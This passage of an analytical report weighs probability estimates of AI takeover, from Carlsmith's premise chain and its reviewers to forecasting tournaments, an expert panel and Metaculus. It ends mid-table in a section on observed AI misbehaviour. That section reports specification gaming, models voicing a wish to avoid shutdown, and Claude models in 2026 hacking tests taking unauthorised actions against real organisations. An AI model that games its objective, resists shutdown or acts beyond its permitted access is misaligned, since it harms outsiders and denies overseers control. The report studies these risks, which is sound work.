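The grades are too close together to show where more research would help, as they were for the TIMER energy model. Counting only Method, Empirical basis and Validation, for an evidence score out of 12, makes the differences clearer. So does measuring each premise's influence by varying it across the reviewers' range while the other five stay at Carlsmith's values.

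Ten reviewers gave answers that fit this calculation, although Wallace skipped the last premise. The table leaves out the highest and lowest answers for each premise, so that no single reviewer sets the range.

| Premise | Reviewers' range | Resulting total | Evidence score | Position on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25–77% | 2.0–6.1% | 5 | Moderate influence, fair support |
| Incentives | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% | 3 | Low influence, weak support |
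| Alignment difficulty | 15–75% | 1.9–9.6% | 2 | Danger zone |
| High-impact failures | 30–90% | 2.4–7.1% | 2 | Edge of the danger zone |
| Disempowerment | 20–90% | 2.6–11.6% | 1 | Deepest in the danger zone |
| Catastrophe | 70–98% | 3.8–5.3% | 1 | Low influence, very weak support |

Disempowerment shifts the total by nine percentage points, more than any other premise, and shares the lowest evidence score. Alignment difficulty is second, at nearly eight points. With Thorstad's answers included, Alignment difficulty alone could lower the total to 0.01%, and Disempowerment could lower it to 0.06%. Catastrophe has equally poor evidence but affects the total much less, because most reviewers agree that permanent disempowerment would be very bad.

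This measure of influence reflects only how much the reviewers disagree about each of Carlsmith's premises, because doubling any factor in a product doubles the answer. If all the reviewers shared the same mistaken view on Incentives, that premise would look unimportant.

Other groups also disagreed most about Disempowerment, which makes the result more credible. The superforecasters' median for it was an eighth of Carlsmith's figure. The health economist Bates separately surveyed people interested in AI risk and found that self-described experts put it at 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents. The two groups' averages were much closer for most of the other steps. According to Bates, we would learn more about the danger by finding out whether people could contain a misbehaving AI than by finding out about any other step.

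### Why other chains give other answers

The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) was the basis for a much lower estimate than its raw answers suggest. Bates first searched online forums for models that gave a probability for each step to an AI catastrophe, but found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. Bates therefore asked 42 people about six similar steps, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and setting no deadline. One step separated AI that escapes control from AI that obeys someone who wants a catastrophe.

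The product of the average answers is 18.7%, but Bates's headline figure is 1.6%. That figure comes from a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. One low answer makes the product low even if the others are high. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%.

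Bates's estimate is lower because it uses the *geometric mean*, not because the answers are drawn at random. Multiplying all 5,000 results together and taking the 5,000th root gives 1.6%. When a computer draws the answers independently, the ordinary average of the products must be close to the product of the averages, 18.7%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 20%, halfway between the two, but the geometric mean is only 2%.

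A geometric mean stops a few very high answers from dominating, but it lets very low answers pull the result down sharply. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers answered all six questions in a usable form. If we multiply each reviewer's six answers together, the geometric mean of the nine products is 1.2%, or 4.7% without Thorstad. Leaving him out only moves the ordinary average from 11.2% to 12.6%. Bates concedes that 1.6% may not be the fair betting odds and would rather readers looked at the whole distribution. The distribution is more useful than the headline figure because it shows that respondents' answers are consistent with both a negligible danger and an extreme one.

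Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, replaced the chain with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network contains 11 propositions, grouped rather like the evidence in a murder trial. The AI must have a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (a way around human control) and the means (enough power to cause the disaster). It must also exist, and people's incentives affect whether they build and deploy it.

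The network can represent a cause that affects several steps at once. For example, a workable AGI design makes misaligned goals, escape from control and the AI's existence all more likely. If the person deploying the AI can see that it is misaligned and uncontrollable, the probability of an incentive to deploy it falls from 80% to 1%. Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for the deployer's choice, although he considers warnings and caution when he sets his numbers.

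Pilditch's estimate is 1.68% by 2070, or 5.32% if someone has built AGI by then. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption of a 20% chance that the world's connected systems would give an AI enough power to cause an existential disaster. Raising that chance to 40% would roughly double the estimates. Pilditch recommends more research on this assumption and describes several other inputs as placeholders.

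The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) kept Carlsmith's six premises and built them into interactive software that lets users choose their own probabilities. The model represents disagreement between experts as a separate layer of uncertainty. Users can also combine the chain's estimate with general reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of detailed predictions about the future. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give those reasons as much weight as the chain.

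The participants also found problems with the premises. Some takeovers might involve only manipulation and economic pressure, so it seemed odd to require every takeover to first cause a trillion dollars of damage. For that reason, the High-impact failures premise scored only 2 for Fit. The Alignment difficulty premise had a different problem. Even if safe systems are hard to build, a careful developer might have built some, and these could help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to average over worlds with and without such safe systems.

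Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could avoid destruction. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Under "alignment", powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us, and under "oversight", people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to. These are layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

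P(doom) = P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails, given 1) × P(layer 3 fails, given 1–2) × P(layer 4 fails, given 1–3)

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk, but the confidence needed depends on how low the estimate is. An estimate below 1% requires each layer to have about a 68% chance of working, which doesn't sound extreme. An estimate below LeCun's reported 0.01% requires more than 90% for each layer, including those that matter only after the others have failed.

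Mathematically, this is still a chain of events leading to disaster, but it shifts the burden of explanation to critics. They can call each of Carlsmith's steps speculative, but here they have to say which layer will save us and why. Their answer can also be speculative, as with a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years.

| Estimate | Event | Result | Result if the AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
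| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Bates | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, no deadline | None | 18.7% (product of averages) or 1.6% (geometric mean) |
| Pilditch | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070 | 1.68% | 5.32% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, with 50% per layer | Destruction of humanity within a few thousand years | 6.25% | 25% |

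Carlsmith's and Pilditch's estimates are much closer once both assume that the AI exists. The last row, where the AI exists only if both plateaus have failed, is the hardest to compare. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to run their own lives. They leave out a future in which AI holds political control but lets people live much as they like, which would be a takeover under the definition used here. They also include deliberate misuse of AI. Their estimate would score no more than 2 for Fit.

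### Do more steps make the answer smaller?

People are often reluctant to call anything 95% likely. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each will get 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger guessed that this fallacy was the main methodological reason his estimate differed from Carlsmith's. He also complained that people in the effective altruism movement, which includes many AI risk researchers, tend to publish estimates that are too low.

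The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* recasts Carlsmith's argument with an extra claim, that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Listing that claim separately shouldn't change the product, since it changes nothing about the world, but it probably would if cautious people filled in the numbers.

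Carlsmith tested himself with a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so the shorter chain didn't raise his estimate. He admits this proves little, since he was already used to the longer one. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall risk, compared with 18.7% from the steps, and the experts among them gave 39.1% compared with 29.6%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. These gaps are all in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but other causes, such as routes missing from the chain, could also explain them.

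Carlsmith replies that people answering a single direct question can overlook how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many conditions. Both problems are real, and the bias can also work the other way. Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate of the twelve reviewers, argued that survival is what needs many things to go right. If survival took six steps and a cautious person gave each one 80%, their estimate of humanity's chance of surviving would be 26%. The same reluctance to give high probabilities would then make the estimate of doom too high.

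Lifland makes a related point about the number of developers. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would is 65%. People who imagine a single project while assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's premises could easily miss this.

### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain covers only disasters that pass through every step. Carlsmith points out that someone could build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Less capable systems might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland would raise his estimate from 30% to 35–40% to cover every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

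*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the missing part as a separate term. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is the catastrophe that an analyst has specified:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The second term includes humanity gradually losing its influence without any single disaster. It can't be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total, which is why Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises "lower bounds". The true risk could still be below 5%. If his probability for Disempowerment is eight times too high, as the superforecasters' median would suggest, the product should be below 1%, and the missing routes might not make up the difference.

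The numbers added for routes that a chain leaves out are guesses. Lifland adds 5–10 points and Carlsmith adds one or two, both with hardly any explanation, so these additions would score lower than the chains they are meant to complete.

### When the steps share a cause

The multiplication rule at the start of this section works even when the steps are correlated, although critics sometimes say otherwise. It requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier steps, and people may not adjust their later answers enough to account for those steps.

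Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, two steps towards disaster each have a 90% chance of happening, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But the chance of both steps happening is 81% if alignment is hard and 1% if it's easy, so the true answer is 41%. Someone who properly accounted for the first step having happened would realise that alignment was probably hard, and would put the second step at 82%.

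Averaging people's answers at each step and then multiplying the averages causes the same problem. For the nine complete reviews of Carlsmith, this gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the results gives 11.2%. People who expect trouble at one step tend to expect it at the others, and averaging each step separately loses that connection. Nine people are too few for either figure to mean much, but the difference shows how much the order of the arithmetic can matter.

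The same thing may be happening in Bates's simulation, which combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated steps. Pilditch's network models shared causes explicitly, but it requires guessing many more numbers.

### What do the decimal places mean?

Pilditch reports a probability of 5.32%, with a range of ±3.42 percentage points, but both numbers come from invented inputs, not measurements. Each of the five starting propositions has an uncertainty of ±14.16 points, chosen to cover a broad spread of opinion. Running the model thousands of times accurately calculates what follows from those choices, but doesn't test whether they were right. Reporting the result as "about 5%, if someone builds AGI" would be just as informative.

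Carlsmith is more careful. He writes "~5%", calls the numbers unstable and asks readers to hold them very lightly. He published them because "significant risk" would have been harder to disagree with, and the reviews support that decision. Because he gave 40% for Alignment difficulty, Garfinkel could argue for 15% and Kokotajlo for 75%, and each could explain why. They disagree about how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe, which people can study. An argument over whether the risk is "significant" might never have reached that question.

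## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, which the organisers can check later, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers had nothing to lose by guessing badly. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

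Participants first made forecasts alone. In three further stages they worked in teams, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, argue about them and revise their answers. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. The institute offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

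Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

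The extinction medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the quartiles in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The middle half of the experts' answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from almost zero to 1%. The experts' range is wider than the eightfold gap between the two medians.

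Several of the teams' arguments for low answers were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. For example, millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. These arguments don't apply to a takeover that leaves those people alive. The superforecasters were not asked about takeover, but their probability for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity is between five and six times their probability for extinction.

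### Paying people to predict one another

The organisers couldn't pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its basic form, an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the smaller the squared error, the larger the prize. Everyone has a reason to work carefully, because their own careful forecast is their best clue to what other careful people will conclude.

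Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win only if all three give the same answer. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these could become the shared answer, since nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

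The paper also has a mathematical version. Each forecaster does some research, which gives a noisy estimate of the truth. The forecaster cares about being right, with a weight of α, and about the prize for matching the others, with a weight of π. The best forecast to submit is then:

forecast = (α × best guess at the truth + π × best guess at the others' average) / (α + π)

Forecasters who have only their own research will make the same guess for both, so they submit their honest estimate. A bigger prize makes more research worthwhile, which brings the estimates closer to the truth.

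This result depends on each person's research being as likely to err upwards as downwards. If everyone reads the same misleading literature, both guesses are wrong in the same direction, and a bigger prize only makes people agree more closely on the wrong number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 medians are now public. In a future tournament, people could predict one another's forecasts by slightly adjusting the old medians.

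The method can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues reply that someone on a large opposing team would probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works for an obscure article, but not for confidential test results seen by an AI company's employee, because nobody on the other team could find them.

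In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes by matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the lottery group. On a measure that also covered the ranges people gave, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy. The experiment shows that people will work for this kind of reward, but it can't show that the work helps with a question about 2100, because its questions resolved in less than four weeks and had plenty of past data.

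The tournament used a variant in which, as Hadshar describes it, participants stated their own probability, separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on those predictions. Those who predicted others best also gave lower estimates of risk. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

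The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, so the results don't show that better forecasters were less worried. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. A simpler explanation for the link between low estimates and good scores is that most of those who answered the AI questions were superforecasters with low estimates, so a person with a low estimate could have scored well just by assuming that others agreed.

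### Four months of argument

Hardly any participants in the persuasion tournament were persuaded to change their views. In their 2025 paper on the results, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, as the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome became more distant. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

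People who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for biological threats and nuclear war too. That pattern would be surprising if the disagreement came only from knowledge of AI. Some of the correlation may be reasonable, since AI could make other dangers worse, but some probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

The tournament's format may also have made it harder for people to change their minds. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question by the time they came. Others thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject. The institute later tried a different format with 22 people, who looked for nearer-term events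 that would change their minds. The worried group in that study put AI catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

The tournament's experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters as a group lean towards worry about AI because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. That overlap could help explain the experts' answers, but it is a weak explanation for the superforecasters' answers.

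### What the reviewers criticised

A journal has published the tournament's results. In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research outside the journal system, released two reviews of an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *Evaluation 2*. The Unjournal later had the language model Claude compare the two versions of the paper with the reviewers' suggestions, and published the comparison as *Deep Analysis*, which quotes the summary of the reviews.

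The reviewers criticised the statistics most directly. They wrote that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper hadn't measured how participants' answers depended on one another, and that it combined the answers in inappropriate ways. They also questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training, and whether showing people earlier forecasts had influenced their answers.

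Their complaint about the intervals applies to the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from all causes. One commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that its upper end was only twice its lower end. Like the standard error of the researchers' survey, that interval covers only the uncertainty in the tournament's measurement of its own group's opinion.

According to *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues shared their data for the journal version and added a discussion of the tournament's design. They admit there that letting participants see who held which view may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. They kept essentially the same statistical methods and wrote less about dropouts than in the earlier version. The tournament scores 2 for Peer acceptance because specialists take it seriously enough to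 publish and review it but dispute how its organisers analysed the answers, and the participants themselves never agreed on a number.

### Checking 38 forecasts against events

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute published the comparison in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and explained it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what then happened:

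| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition-style problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

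The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. A single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, explains all four outcomes, so together they favour the experts roughly as much as one question would, perhaps by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

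The experts' advantage also disappeared in other fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology but were more accurate only about AI, so part of their success there may have come from a general expectation of rapid progress.

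The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

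Neither rule can replace the forecasters on takeover, because there are no past takeovers to extrapolate from and a no-change rule would give takeover a probability of zero every year until it happened. But the comparison shows how little the forecasters' judgement added on questions where a simple alternative existed.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views about 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. Short-range skill may be unrelated to long-range judgement, or 38 questions may be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, especially as accuracy varied so little between groups. Either way, nobody can use this record to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

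Both groups score 1 for Validation. Superforecasters entered the tournament with an excellent record, but mostly on geopolitical and economic questions a year or two ahead, so it earns only a 1 for a claim about 2100. Their results on AI don't justify a higher score. The experts did better on AI, but only over three years and on exam scores, and they didn't beat a trend line overall. A stricter assessor could give both groups 0, because the one attempt to connect short-range accuracy with long-range risk forecasts found no connection.

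The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that is not a good reason to scale up their 0.38% estimate. Their median rose to only 1% even when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Most of their disagreement with the worried experts is about what happens after such AI exists, which none of the 38 questions tested.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others cover the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, and labor force participation in rich countries. These questions will be a harder test than the questions about exam scores in 2025 because eight years separate the forecasts from the outcomes. If the people who do best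 on them also share a view about 2100, the Validation score could rise to 2.

### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a much longer record wouldn't help, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

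G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score on each question is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If ε is G's lowest forecast, here 0.01, then F's average score is better by an amount of roughly ε². Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. With N questions, the random error in an average score is about the square root of 0.1/N. To show reliably that F is better, that error has to be much smaller than ε², which takes a number of questions on the order of:

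1 / ε⁴ = 1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

So it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is smaller and it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate tail risks (the risks of very rare events) is "simply empirically undetectable".

That conclusion is too strong because it depends on F and G answering different questions, which means one of them may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. The test would then need about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if all of them were about events with a true probability below 1%.

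Gross exaggeration would show up even sooner. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. The chance of seeing none if 1% were right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the forecasts would already look too high.

Their argument is stronger about the records that forecasters have. Tournaments mostly use questions whose answers are in doubt, since those separate good forecasters from bad ones fastest. Nobody has a list of 300 unrelated AI catastrophes, each with a small chance of happening soon. Someone could compile 300 rare events of other kinds, such as floods and coups, but skill at judging them might not carry over to AI. A good general record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster's 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe is reliable.

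The calculation shows that if people who say 1% or 10% were exaggerating, their scores wouldn't reveal it, but it doesn't show that they are exaggerating.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring gives unsure forecasters a reason to err toward higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. This penalty discourages very low forecasts for most rare events, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to score them. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore give extinction the lowest probability allowed. The 2022 tournament avoided both distortions by rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts, which has the problems described earlier.

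### The expert panel in 2026

The 2022 forecasts are now old, and the institute doesn't update them. It has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. The panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), explains that monthly surveys collect forecasts from computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public. The institute can ask the same people a question again to see whether they change their minds as AI develops. It first did so in the eighth survey, repeating a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, and reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

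The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

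The 2% estimate applies if progress is slow and the 10% estimate if it is rapid, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would get an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. The experts mostly agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

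In 2022, the tournament's AI experts answered nearly the same question without assuming any pace of progress, and their median for 2100 was 12%. The newer panel's answer is lower even when it assumes rapid progress, although four years of surprisingly fast AI development might have been expected to raise it. Experts may have become less worried about what powerful AI would do, but a change in who answered is at least as likely an explanation, since many of the earlier experts had links to effective altruism.

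The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the superforecasters' was 70%, so superforecasters don't always give the lower number. Forecasters most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes. Such an event would fall far short of a takeover and might not involve misaligned AI, but it could happen soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. Both groups thought that if it happens by 2050, there is about a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031.

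Some of the panel's questions depend on what the panellists will later judge to have happened. The institute misreported the responses to one of these questions and corrected its report after readers objected. Such errors are easy to make when a forecast of other people's opinions looks just like a forecast about the world.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a public record. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 76 people there was a 2% chance that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, the same threshold as in the tournament. The combined forecast of 142 people on will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was also 2%.

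Hadshar lists an earlier Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100. The site's estimate seems to have barely changed over three years in which AI progress surprised almost everyone in the tournament. Its users may have already expected that progress, or decided it didn't affect the danger. They may also have had little reason to revisit a question that won't earn them points for another 75 years.

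Metaculus forecasts don't always fit together easily. On a question posted in 2017, users have put the chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 at 1%. That is compatible with a 2% chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people only if at least half of those collapses leave survivors. Different people answered the two questions, possibly months apart, so the mismatch need not be anyone's mistake. Users have also given a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period this century. In 2022, the median forecast for a very similar event was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

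The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* criticizes the fact that some combined forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten, and calls for one as dependable as Metaculus's election forecasts. Metaculus earned that trust because elections recur and it gets regular feedback.

### Scoring the forecasts

The tournament's two medians share a column because the same procedure produced both.

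| Criterion | Tournament, 0.38% and 3% | Panel, 2% or 10% | Metaculus, 2% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 3 | 1–2 | The institute publishes definitions and summaries of participants' reasons; Metaculus users need not give names or reasons |
| Method | 2–3 | 2 | 2 | All three methods are recognised but disputed for this purpose; the tournament added debate and tested incentives |
| Empirical basis | 1 | 1 | 1 | Educated guesses |
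| Peer acceptance | 2 | 1 | 1 | Reviewers have examined the tournament closely; the other two numbers have had little scrutiny |
| Fit to the event | 2 | 2 | 2 | All three ask about mass death, which could happen without a takeover and need not follow one |
| Validation | 1 | 0–1 | 1 | Short-range records only; the panel is new |
| Total out of 24 | 11–12 | 9–10 | 8–9 | |
| Grade | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3–0.4 | |

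The tournament's Method score is a range because assessors could reasonably disagree about the experts. Only 29 experts answered the AI extinction question, and experts overall dropped out at a high rate. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject all such probabilities as a basis for policy, call the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind.

The tournament's grade of 0.5 is slightly better than the 0.4–0.5 for the survey of AI researchers because it had clearer reasons, better incentives and a check against events. The survey offered no reward for accuracy. The tournament scores 1 for empirical basis, the same as Christiano's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only the same kinds of speculation other people offer. Participants had an incentive to think hard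 about the evidence, but in 2022 there was very little evidence about how a highly capable AI system would behave.

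## Tests and observation of AI models

Researchers can now watch capable AI systems misbehave, which the tournament's participants could hardly do in 2022. Researchers give an AI model a task, record what it does and count how often it breaks the rules. These counts score well on Empirical basis and badly on Fit to the event, the opposite of how Christiano's guess scores.

### Where the evidence stood in 2023

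Rose Hadshar surveyed the earlier evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She read the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on this risk, but no sceptics.

The best-supported claim was that AI systems engage in *specification gaming*, doing what their designers literally asked for instead of what they meant. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race. The agent scored more by going in circles, even while crashing and catching fire, than by finishing. Hadshar points to a list of more than 70 such cases. Most come from toy environments, but a few systems have caused harm in real use. One healthcare system used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower, and the system rated them as healthier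 than they were.

She found weaker evidence for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. All her examples were demonstrations, and it is often hard to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. The distinction matters because the dangerous systems are those that stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. A system that has learned to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph, for example, will diagnose badly, so people are unlikely to deploy it.

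For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments but hardly any observations. Some language models had produced statements about wanting power or avoiding shutdown, but these may only have been imitations of their training data. She knew of no public example of a misaligned system seeking power in the real world, and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". One of her interviewees, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, gave about 60% of the weight to conceptual arguments and 40% to examples, and added that she was partly making those numbers up.

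### Counting rule-breaking in 2026

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave it internet access, which was normal for such tests at the time, and ran it without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

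Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts that the scan missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

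These are all counts of AI models doing unauthorised things to outsiders, but the rates are nothing like one another:

| Where investigators looked | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
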